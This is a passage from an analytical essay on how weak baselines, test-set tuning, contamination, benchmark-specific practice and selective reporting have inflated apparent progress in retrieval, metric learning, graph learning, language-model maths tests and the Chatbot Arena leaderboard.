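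Kharazmi and colleagues tested additivity on systems that teams had entered in TREC. In the larger of two experiments, they applied nine versions of diversification, a technique that reorders results to cover more of a query's possible meanings, to 71 search systems. One of the more successful versions significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak systems, 25 of the 42 middling ones and one of the ten strong ones. Several other versions made strong systems significantly worse. The strong systems still had room to improve, since a perfect reordering of the same results would have scored 24% higher on average than the diversified rankings. In the second experiment, on searches of short social media posts, a different technique showed the same pattern across 30 systems.

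These gains over weak systems are probably repeatable. The mistake is to treat them as advances on the best system.

### Neural ranking against an old method

Nearly ten years after the survey, when retrieval researchers were enthusiastic about neural networks, Lin (2018) argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that the problem had not gone away. Lin compared the results of two recent neural papers with an older method that starts from BM25, a 1990s formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. A second step, RM3, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again.

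In one of the papers, the neural method scored 0.297 and a version of the older approach scored 0.287. Lin carefully tuned BM25 and RM3 on the same data split and also got 0.297, so the whole gain disappeared. In the other paper, the best neural method scored 0.272 against 0.238 for BM25, while Lin's version of the older method reached 0.299. Lin thought the main reason was that researchers put less effort into tuning a baseline, since a better baseline only makes their own result look smaller.

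Two papers could be unrepresentative, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, gathered 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with scores on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with 249 usable queries. They found no clear upward trend in the scores, and the highest dated from 2009. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median entry from the original 2004 evaluation, and in 60% even the best result scored below BM25 with RM3 at its default settings.

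They also tested whether gains add up by applying five neural models on top of the tuned older method. Only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. The table shows where DRMM's scores fall.

| Result on Robust04 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| BM25, as reported in the DRMM paper | 0.255 |
| Median TREC entry, 2004 | 0.258 |
| DRMM, as reported in its own paper | 0.279 |
| BM25 with RM3, tuned | 0.303 |
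| The same with DRMM added | 0.315 |
| Best TREC entry, 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best result in the 109 papers, from 2009 | 0.369 |

DRMM gained 0.024 over the baseline its inventors chose and 0.012 over the stronger one, about half as much. The other four models changed the score by between −0.004 and +0.002. Yang and colleagues concede that they tested one software toolkit's versions of these models, which may not match the originals. Record scores were also not the goal of some of the 109 papers. Those about speed, for example, had no particular need for a strong baseline.

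### What changed with pretrained models

In late 2018, before Yang and colleagues published, Google released BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text before being trained for any particular task. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes its effect on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. BM25 scored 0.165. The best model on 2 January 2019 scored 0.281, and five days later a model based on BERT scored 0.359.

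*Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) reports that BERT beat the baselines on Robust04 by about 10% on short queries and 20% on queries written as sentences. The authors chose those baselines, and margins of this kind had misled the field before, so other results are stronger evidence. At TREC in 2019, models based on BERT did substantially better than earlier neural models across entries by different teams. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) reports that T5, a later pretrained model, achieved the highest Robust04 scores known to the authors after being fine-tuned only on MS MARCO. They used the Robust04 judgements only for the final test, so tuning on that collection could not have raised the scores.

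In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), Lin took back the criticism, though the methods in the earlier papers were still no better than a well-tuned older one. The corrected trend also had limits as a forecast, because a line through the Robust04 scores up to 2018 would have predicted almost no progress just before a large jump.

Scores have kept rising since, but it has become harder to say why. In *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*, Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026) examined 143 publications and found that systems using large language models have scored about 20% higher on Robust04 since 2023. On a newer collection from TREC 2020, such systems beat the best original entry by 8.8%. The paper also reports signs of contamination in both collections. Leaving out the affected queries lowers the scores, but the remaining uncertainty is too wide to tell how much of the rise comes from better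 methods rather than memorised test material.

### Metric learning under equal conditions

Researchers could detect the problem in retrieval from the published scores alone, but they had to rerun the old methods to detect it in metric learning, where the published scores had risen.

A metric learning network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings indicates how different the images are. Most of the research concerned the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The contrastive loss, from 2006, penalises pairs of matching images that lie too far apart and pairs of non-matching images that lie too close. The triplet loss, which also dates from 2006, uses three images at a time:

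max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here a is a reference image, p is a matching image, n is a non-matching image, d is the distance between embeddings, and m is a margin the researcher chooses. The loss is zero when the non-matching image is at least m farther from the reference than the matching image is.

Dozens of refinements followed. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many authors reported more than twice the accuracy obtained with the contrastive loss, and nearly 1.5 times that obtained with the triplet loss. To check these gains, Musgrave et al. re-ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three standard image collections, of birds (CUB200), cars (Cars196) and products sold online (SOP).

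Every method used the same network, image processing and embedding size, and each was tuned with 50 rounds of automated search. Musgrave and colleagues ran the search on half of the categories in each collection, such as half of the bird species, and kept the other half for testing. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same category.

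| Collection | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Average of 12 later methods | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SOP | 73.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

No later method beat the 2006 contrastive loss on the bird pictures. Across the three collections (birds, cars and products), the later methods averaged between 3% below and 2% above it in relative terms, while many papers had reported improvements of more than 100%. Their average lead over the triplet loss was 2% to 5%, compared with nearly 50% in some papers. The best later methods gained 3 or 4 points on cars and products, so there was some progress, though it was small.

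Equal conditions can also put a method at a disadvantage. FastAP, a loss from 2019, was among the weakest when training used 32 images at a time, but it caught up with the others on CUB200 when Musgrave and colleagues raised the number to 256. The flat trend they found also applies only to loss functions. Complete systems did become more accurate over these years because image networks in general got much better, but that improvement was wrongly credited to the new losses.

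### Where the metric learning gains came from

Much of the apparent gain over the two oldest methods, the contrastive and triplet losses, came from a 2016 paper that implemented both badly. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the methods' low scores to this paper. Its code used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs when N is 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later authors mostly copied the resulting scores without running the methods again.

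A relative gain of 100% implies a very low baseline. If a new method scored 65% on CUB200, for example, the contrastive loss would have to score below 33% for the claim to be true. GoogleNet, a network many of these papers used, scores 41% on the same pictures before any metric learning.

Authors also changed the network. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that had used GoogleNet. Even without metric learning, ResNet50 scores 7.6 points higher than GoogleNet on the bird dataset, CUB200, and 9.6 points higher on the car dataset. Some authors used larger embeddings than their competitors, which also raises accuracy. Others described a simple way of cropping the training images in their papers but used a more effective one in their code. In the code for one 2019 method, the authors noted that freezing part of the network added 2 points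 on CUB200, but they left this out of the paper.

Most authors also tuned on the test set. They split each collection into training and test categories, with no validation set for choosing settings. During training they checked accuracy on the test categories at regular intervals and reported the highest value. This combines best-of-k reporting with test-set reuse, and it favours whichever method its author tunes most.

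### Graph learning in 2026

These habits persist in graph machine learning, which deals with data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, the score given for at least one method was significantly worse than one that another paper had already reported by the time of publication.

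The share of individual results that are outdated is much lower, at 16.8%. Both figures can be right because a paper has many chances to include an outdated result. If a paper had six comparable results, each with an independent 16.8% chance of being outdated, it would include at least one outdated result about 67% of the time.

Ritzert also measured how much the outdated scores matter, using the fraction

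|paper − best for this method| / |paper − best for any method|

Suppose an author reports 70% for an old method, someone else has already reached 76% with it, and the record for any method is 80%. The poor score then accounts for 6 points of the old method's apparent 10-point deficit, so the fraction is 6/10. The fraction was at least one half in 38.5% of cases. On a group of datasets called the Long Range Graph Benchmark, the figure was 75%. For one of these datasets, the original paper gave a low score for a simple, well-known network that held the record once other researchers tuned it. Newer designs called graph transformers had therefore looked like a bigger advance than they were.

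Some of the 67.1% is probably noise. Ritzert compares each score with the highest one recorded, and for a popular baseline that many authors have run, the highest score will be partly due to luck. The significance tests don't correct for this, and they count any difference as significant when neither paper gives a measure of spread. Different authors may also use the same name for slightly different methods. However, the extraction found only about 64% of the eligible results in a hand-checked sample, so it will have missed some better scores, which pushes the figure down.

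Ritzert does not re-run the methods, so the study can't give a corrected rate of progress the way Musgrave and colleagues did. Outdated baselines inflate the gains that authors claim, but they don't raise the record. They can still make a frontier line steeper if its first point is an old method that nobody had tuned properly. When someone later tunes that method, the line rises as if a better design had arrived.

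### How much was noise

The published retrieval figures allow a rough estimate of how much noise and weak baselines can each inflate a reported gain. Yang and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0032 for DRMM's gain of 0.012 to 0.014 over the tuned baseline, which implies a standard error between 0.004 and 0.005. A researcher who tried ten equally good variants and reported the luckiest would report a gain of about 0.007 by chance alone. Replacing the tuned older method with a baseline at the TREC median adds 0.045 to the apparent gain. A weak baseline could therefore add about six times as much as picking the best of ten variants, and about ten times the standard error.

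In metric learning the difference is larger still. Musgrave and colleagues report confidence intervals that are typically about 0.3 points either way for averages of ten runs, which implies that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Reporting the best of ten runs instead of the average would add about 0.7 points. Comparing methods on unequal networks could add 8 or 10 points, and the copied scores for the oldest methods were probably too low by tens of points. Only the effect of tuning on the test set remains unknown, because Musgrave and colleagues corrected it together with everything else. It may account for a good part of the rise among the later methods, but it can't explain the gap to the 2006 losses, since equal treatment closed most of that gap by raising the old scores.

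Selection mattered more than these estimates suggest, but mainly through the choice of baselines. Lin describes authors who chose which earlier results to include in their tables and often left out better ones. Conferences rarely accept a retrieval paper that doesn't beat its baselines, and choosing a weak baseline is an easier way to do that than getting a lucky run. No calculation can cleanly separate this selective reporting from weak baselines, because the selection consists of choosing a weak baseline. The authors may not have meant to mislead anyone, and Lin attributes the pattern to ordinary confirmation bias.

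### Why more papers would not have helped

Weak baselines bias every reported gain upward, so averaging doesn't remove the error they cause, just as it doesn't remove the error from selection. With the retrieval figures above, averaging 100 papers would cut the random error from about 0.0045 to 0.00045 but leave the bias at 0.045.

Copying makes this worse, because ten papers that take a baseline score from the same source contain only one measurement. Musgrave and colleagues' chart of published results is a good example. For the older methods, they plotted the average score across every paper that had included them (11 papers for the contrastive loss and 12 for the triplet loss), and the chart still shows a steep rise.

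In retrieval, averaging the absolute scores from the 108 papers, rather than their reported gains, gave a nearly correct slope. The scores included the same weak baselines, but those baselines were about as weak in 2008 as in 1998, so they had little effect on the trend. This method fails when test conditions improve along with the methods being tested, as they did in metric learning. There, the only remedy was to rerun the old methods with the same network and as much tuning as the new ones. Researchers have tested claims about new training optimizers in the same way.

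## Mathematics tests for language models: new questions of the same kind

The relaxed view is harder to defend for language models than for the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested, because language models learn from web text that may include the test questions, their answers, or thousands of similar exercises. Mathematics is good for checking whether this has exaggerated progress, because the answers are easy to mark and people write new questions of the same kind every year.

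### A school test written again

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that each need only a few steps of basic arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new version called GSM1k at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one to match, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

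Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems in GSM1k were harder than the old ones in GSM8K, as the new ImageNet photographs had turned out to be. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GSM1k is therefore about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

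The latest version of the paper covers 63 models. On average they scored 2.1 points lower on the new questions, but 11 scored higher. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
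| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions at almost every size and release. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, hardly dropped.

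For a model that solves half the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a typical drop for any one model could be due to chance. The largest drops also tend to be overestimates, because choosing the largest favors models that had bad luck (the winner's curse). Zhang and colleagues tested every model again with different worked examples in the prompt. The ten models with the largest drops in the first test lost 6.2 points on average in that test and 3.9 in the second. Some of that change may come from the prompts, since the first used examples from GSM8K and the second did not.

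Between Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, accuracy rose by 37.9 points on the old questions and 38.5 on the new ones. A frontier line through GSM8K scores would therefore have had about the right slope. For small open models, the gap between the two gains depended on the prompt. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose by 36.1 points on the old questions and 33.2 on the new ones with the first prompt, and by 40.5 and 40.6 with the second.

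Memorisation of test questions explains part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions reached it indirectly, through the system that rewarded its reasoning during training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company excluded test questions from only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers.

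### Thirty questions and many claims

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and researchers increasingly turned to competition problems. Many used AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US olympiad. One year's AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves 30% of them, a single run has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points.

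Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, used this test to check a wave of papers on training small models to reason. They first ran nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the full range from lowest to highest score, because a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later ten-run results, models that solved between a quarter and a little over half of the questions had standard deviations of 3 to 9 points.

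With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs would beat the average by 7.7 points. Many of the papers started from a small DeepSeek model, R1-Distill 1.5B, which averages 28.7% on AIME 2024. Its best run in ten would score about 36%, close to the 37.0% average of the best improved version. An author who ran each model once could easily have credited a new method with a gain that came from luck.

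Some of the claimed gains are more likely due to unequal test conditions than to luck. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models built on R1-Distill, reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, they had averaged 32 answers per question, which should reduce the noise to about 1 point. Yet on the rerun, their models beat R1-Distill by only 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and by up to 15 points with temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

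Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested each of the published models ten times under the same conditions, on AIME 2024 and on the following year's questions. The table shows gains in percentage points. Reinforcement learning here means rewarding a model for correct answers, while supervised training means having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Method | Type of training | Compared with | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
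|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement | R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.4 | 8.4 |
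| s1.1 | Supervised | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |

DeepScaleR, Open Reasoner Zero and the supervised methods kept their gains on the new questions, but LIMR and Oat-Zero lost theirs completely. The 2025 questions were harder, which lowers scores and shrinks gains, but not by enough to explain the loss. Qwen2.5-Math scored 20.7% on the old questions and 8.7% on the new ones, so a real improvement the size of LIMR's should still have added 5 or 6 points.

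Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of the reinforcement methods applied to R1-Distill brought no significant gain. This is a little harsh, because one of their charts compares these methods with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, and an average of ten runs has only about a third of that noise. On this basis, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's on AIME 2025 is about 2.3. Those figures don't account for chance in which 30 questions each contest contained. Several of the methods probably helped, though by much less than originally reported.

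Large gains on AIME 2024 mostly carried over to the 2025 questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, and OpenThinker2, a supervised model, scored 53.0%. On the 2025 questions they scored 7.3% and 41.0%. The gains did not extend evenly to other mathematics tests, however. On MATH500, a 500-problem test, OpenThinker2 scored 6.7 points lower than the earlier OpenThinker. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that OpenThinker2's developers chose training data to suit particular benchmarks.

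### Each year's contest as a new test

Contests like AIME give AI researchers a new test of the same kind every year at no cost. The organisers write the problems and check that they are original, and thousands of people take the same test. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that runs models on new contests within hours or days of their publication. By the time of the paper, the project had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025.

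Human results help to separate contamination from difficulty, because people's scores will also fall if the 2025 questions are harder than those of 2024. Balunovic and colleagues paired the 2024 and 2025 scores that put a contestant at the same rank among humans, then checked whether the models' scores followed the same relationship. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 questions than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

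These gaps are much larger than those on GSM1k. The gaps were far smaller on HMMT, a university-run tournament for school students that is less prominent and so less likely to appear in training data. A trend based on AIME 2024 could therefore be too steep, because only models from after the contest had a chance to learn its answers. Even in a new contest, some problems may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online in a similar form, although most were easy and did not affect the overall results.

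The order of the models was fairly stable. Rank correlations between AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC, were above 0.8, which resembles the ImageNet result. As with ImageNet, this agreement does little to establish the order of models with similar scores. GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 finished within 1 point of each other across four contests, and any of them could have been first.

The published margins are also too narrow for generalising to other questions. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5 an average of 91.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. They asked each of the 130 questions four times and treated the answers as 520 independent trials, but a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. If GPT-5 always gave the same answer to a given question, the margin would be 4.9 points.

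Both margins are small compared with the long-run change. On HMMT 2025, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, while Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 92.5%. Grok 4 came out after the contest, so its training data could have included the questions. But contamination would have to add more than 80 percentage points to explain the whole rise, and Balunovic and colleagues found little sign of contamination on this contest.

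### Practising the kind of question

New questions can reveal that a model has memorised old ones, but not that it was trained on thousands of similar exercises, because that training helps equally with both. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating. A developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results, without using a test question.

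Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. If newer models have practised more, the bias grows with release date and makes the trend too steep. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with 56 models, split at November 2023, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They described each model's accuracy A with the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

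C is the computing power used in training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is the remaining error. The important quantity is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

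They then gave every model the same practice and repeated the comparison.

1. They collected practice material that was not from the tests: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.
2. They trained each of the 56 models on the material for three full passes.
3. They tested the models again and fitted the same equation to the new scores.

After this, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. Older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a lot, while newer ones gained little.

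In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models. They trained copies of these models on practice material, and the copies then outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones. When both groups received further practice, the lead disappeared.

Leaked questions could instead explain newer models' advantage, at least on MMLU. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no apparent advantage. An advantage appeared when they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorised answers should have helped in the original style too, so practice with the format is a better explanation.

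The evidence about format is weaker for GSM8K, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics. Giving every model the same practice may therefore remove real differences in skill along with differences in preparation. Whether the 19 points are a bias also depends on what the chart is meant to show. They are real progress if it is meant to show how well models solve school mathematics problems, but not if it uses GSM8K to measure reasoning in general.

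Much of the trend also remains after the adjustment. Because θ compares models trained with equal computing power, it excludes gains from using more. A chart of scores by date would still rise after the adjustment, but more slowly. The adjustment most weakens the claim that developers had learned to get much more out of the same computing power. After equal practice, newer models improved only modestly on the best results for a given amount of computing power.

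Developers also have a reason to keep increasing the practice. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, models benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that no stable outcome exists under current rules, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing how it tunes its model. Under mild conditions, tuning every model equally before the test produces a single stable outcome that ranks the models by their underlying quality.

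### Rankings after equal practice

Equal practice also makes different tests agree more closely. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026; first posted in 2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without equal practice. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

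The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. At 0.55, the two tests disagreed about the order of nearly a quarter of the pairs of models despite testing similar skills, which shows how far language models had departed from the ImageNet pattern.

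Sampling noise cannot account for this, because practice leaves the number of test questions unchanged. Much of the disagreement must have come from uneven preparation. After practice, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. One trend can therefore more reasonably summarise many benchmarks, but only for a model's potential after tuning. The ordinary test measures the performance a customer gets from the model as sold.

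The 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. The method also needs suitable training questions for every test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version based on reinforcement learning that needs no such data and also brings the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together.

### The perfect Olympiad scores

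The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much harder than AIME. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100%, according to AFP's report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of the 42 points the year before, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

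The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human help and that the organisers marked the answers. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

The difference between 35 and 42 points is one problem, which could be due to luck. A system with a five-in-six chance of solving each problem would get all six right about one time in three. Selective reporting adds to the doubt, because a company has less reason to announce its score if its system missed a problem. However, InternetUA also reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other systems and that all four scored 42. If six systems each had a one-in-three chance of a perfect score,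 all six would succeed about once in 700 times. That calculation assumes their results are independent, which is doubtful because they all face the same six problems.

Test conditions can matter more than a year of progress. The two companies earned 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, but Balunovic and colleagues measured 16 for GPT-5, the best of the six models they tried. They had each model write 32 proofs per problem and select its own best one. A judge who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores without this selection would have been below 10%. A chart that used 16 points for 2025 and 42 for 2026 would show a rise of 26 points, instead of the 7 it would show if it started from 35.

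Neither starting point casts doubt on the long-run improvement. The large distortions in this section, from contamination on AIME 2024 and practice on GSM8K, are mostly 20 points or less. In 2023, Llama 2 70B solved only about half of a set of school arithmetic problems. Even a system with a one-in-ten chance of solving each Olympiad problem would solve all six only about once in a million attempts.

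## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of several private versions

Outsiders usually can't count the scores a company chose not to announce. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, is a partial exception. In early 2025, outside researchers found a way to count the unreleased models that companies were testing there under code names. Their work is the clearest evidence so far that AI companies had several results to choose from before publishing one.

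### From votes to ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena to the public in May 2023. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena tells users that only votes made before the models' names appear count towards the rankings.

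The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from paired contests. It gives each competitor a rating R, so that the chance of i beating j is

1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model that leads another by 10 points wins 51% of the time, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired.

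Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that a rating based on n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of 347.4/√n. That is 11.0 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000.

Arena prints a confidence interval beside each rating to account for luck in which users and requests a model happened to get. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the intervals widened in July 2025, when the company began giving less weight to battles that occur often. But the intervals are calculated as if each model were the only one its developer had tested, so they leave out the luck of picking the best of several. They also leave out any difference between the model users voted on and the one the developer released.

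### Counting the hidden versions

In March 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, published rules that limit the leaderboard to models the public can use (LMSYS, 2024). A company can test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and release one of them, and the ratings of the others never appear on the leaderboard.

To find these versions, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model what it was called and who had trained it. They traced 27 unreleased versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Answers from another 14 models did not identify who had trained them.

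These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its own origin. They also cover the three months just before the Llama 4 launch, so other companies may have tested as many versions before their own launches. Singh and colleagues never saw the private ratings, so they could not check whether Meta published its highest one.

Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 for the public ranking. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version. Until it did, a trend line would have included a rating for a model that differed from the released one.

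Both sides of the dispute that followed had a stake in it. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. The leaderboard's operators depend on the companies they rank to supply new models.

### One model, two ratings

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a confidence interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two ratings of the same model should therefore differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that could keep the higher of two such ratings would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

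They also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

To estimate the effect of testing more versions, they simulated battles for a family of models whose true ratings varied around 1200. With 20 versions, the highest rating was about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.)

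Private testing also benefits a company by giving it the requests that users send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

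Singh and colleagues tested how much this data helps by training three copies of a model with different amounts of it. They compared the copies on ArenaHard, a test in which another language model judges answers to 500 difficult Arena requests. The copy trained with no Arena data beat a fixed opponent 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the first scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%, so the benefit seems specific to the kind of request people make on the Arena.

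### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the findings. LMArena objected mainly to the simulation, which in an earlier version showed a gain of more than 100 points. It pointed out that the result depended on how much the versions differed in true quality, a figure the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a gain that would shrink as new votes arrived.

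A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up real differences between versions of a model with luck in their ratings. The operators consider it part of a benchmark's job to help a company find the best version, so only the luck is an error.

The operators also defended how they had treated companies:

- Any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and large companies submitted more because they built more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.
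- The rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024.
- The site showed the best models more often because users wanted to try them.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard statistics, compared with the 8.8% that the operators attributed to the paper.

The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

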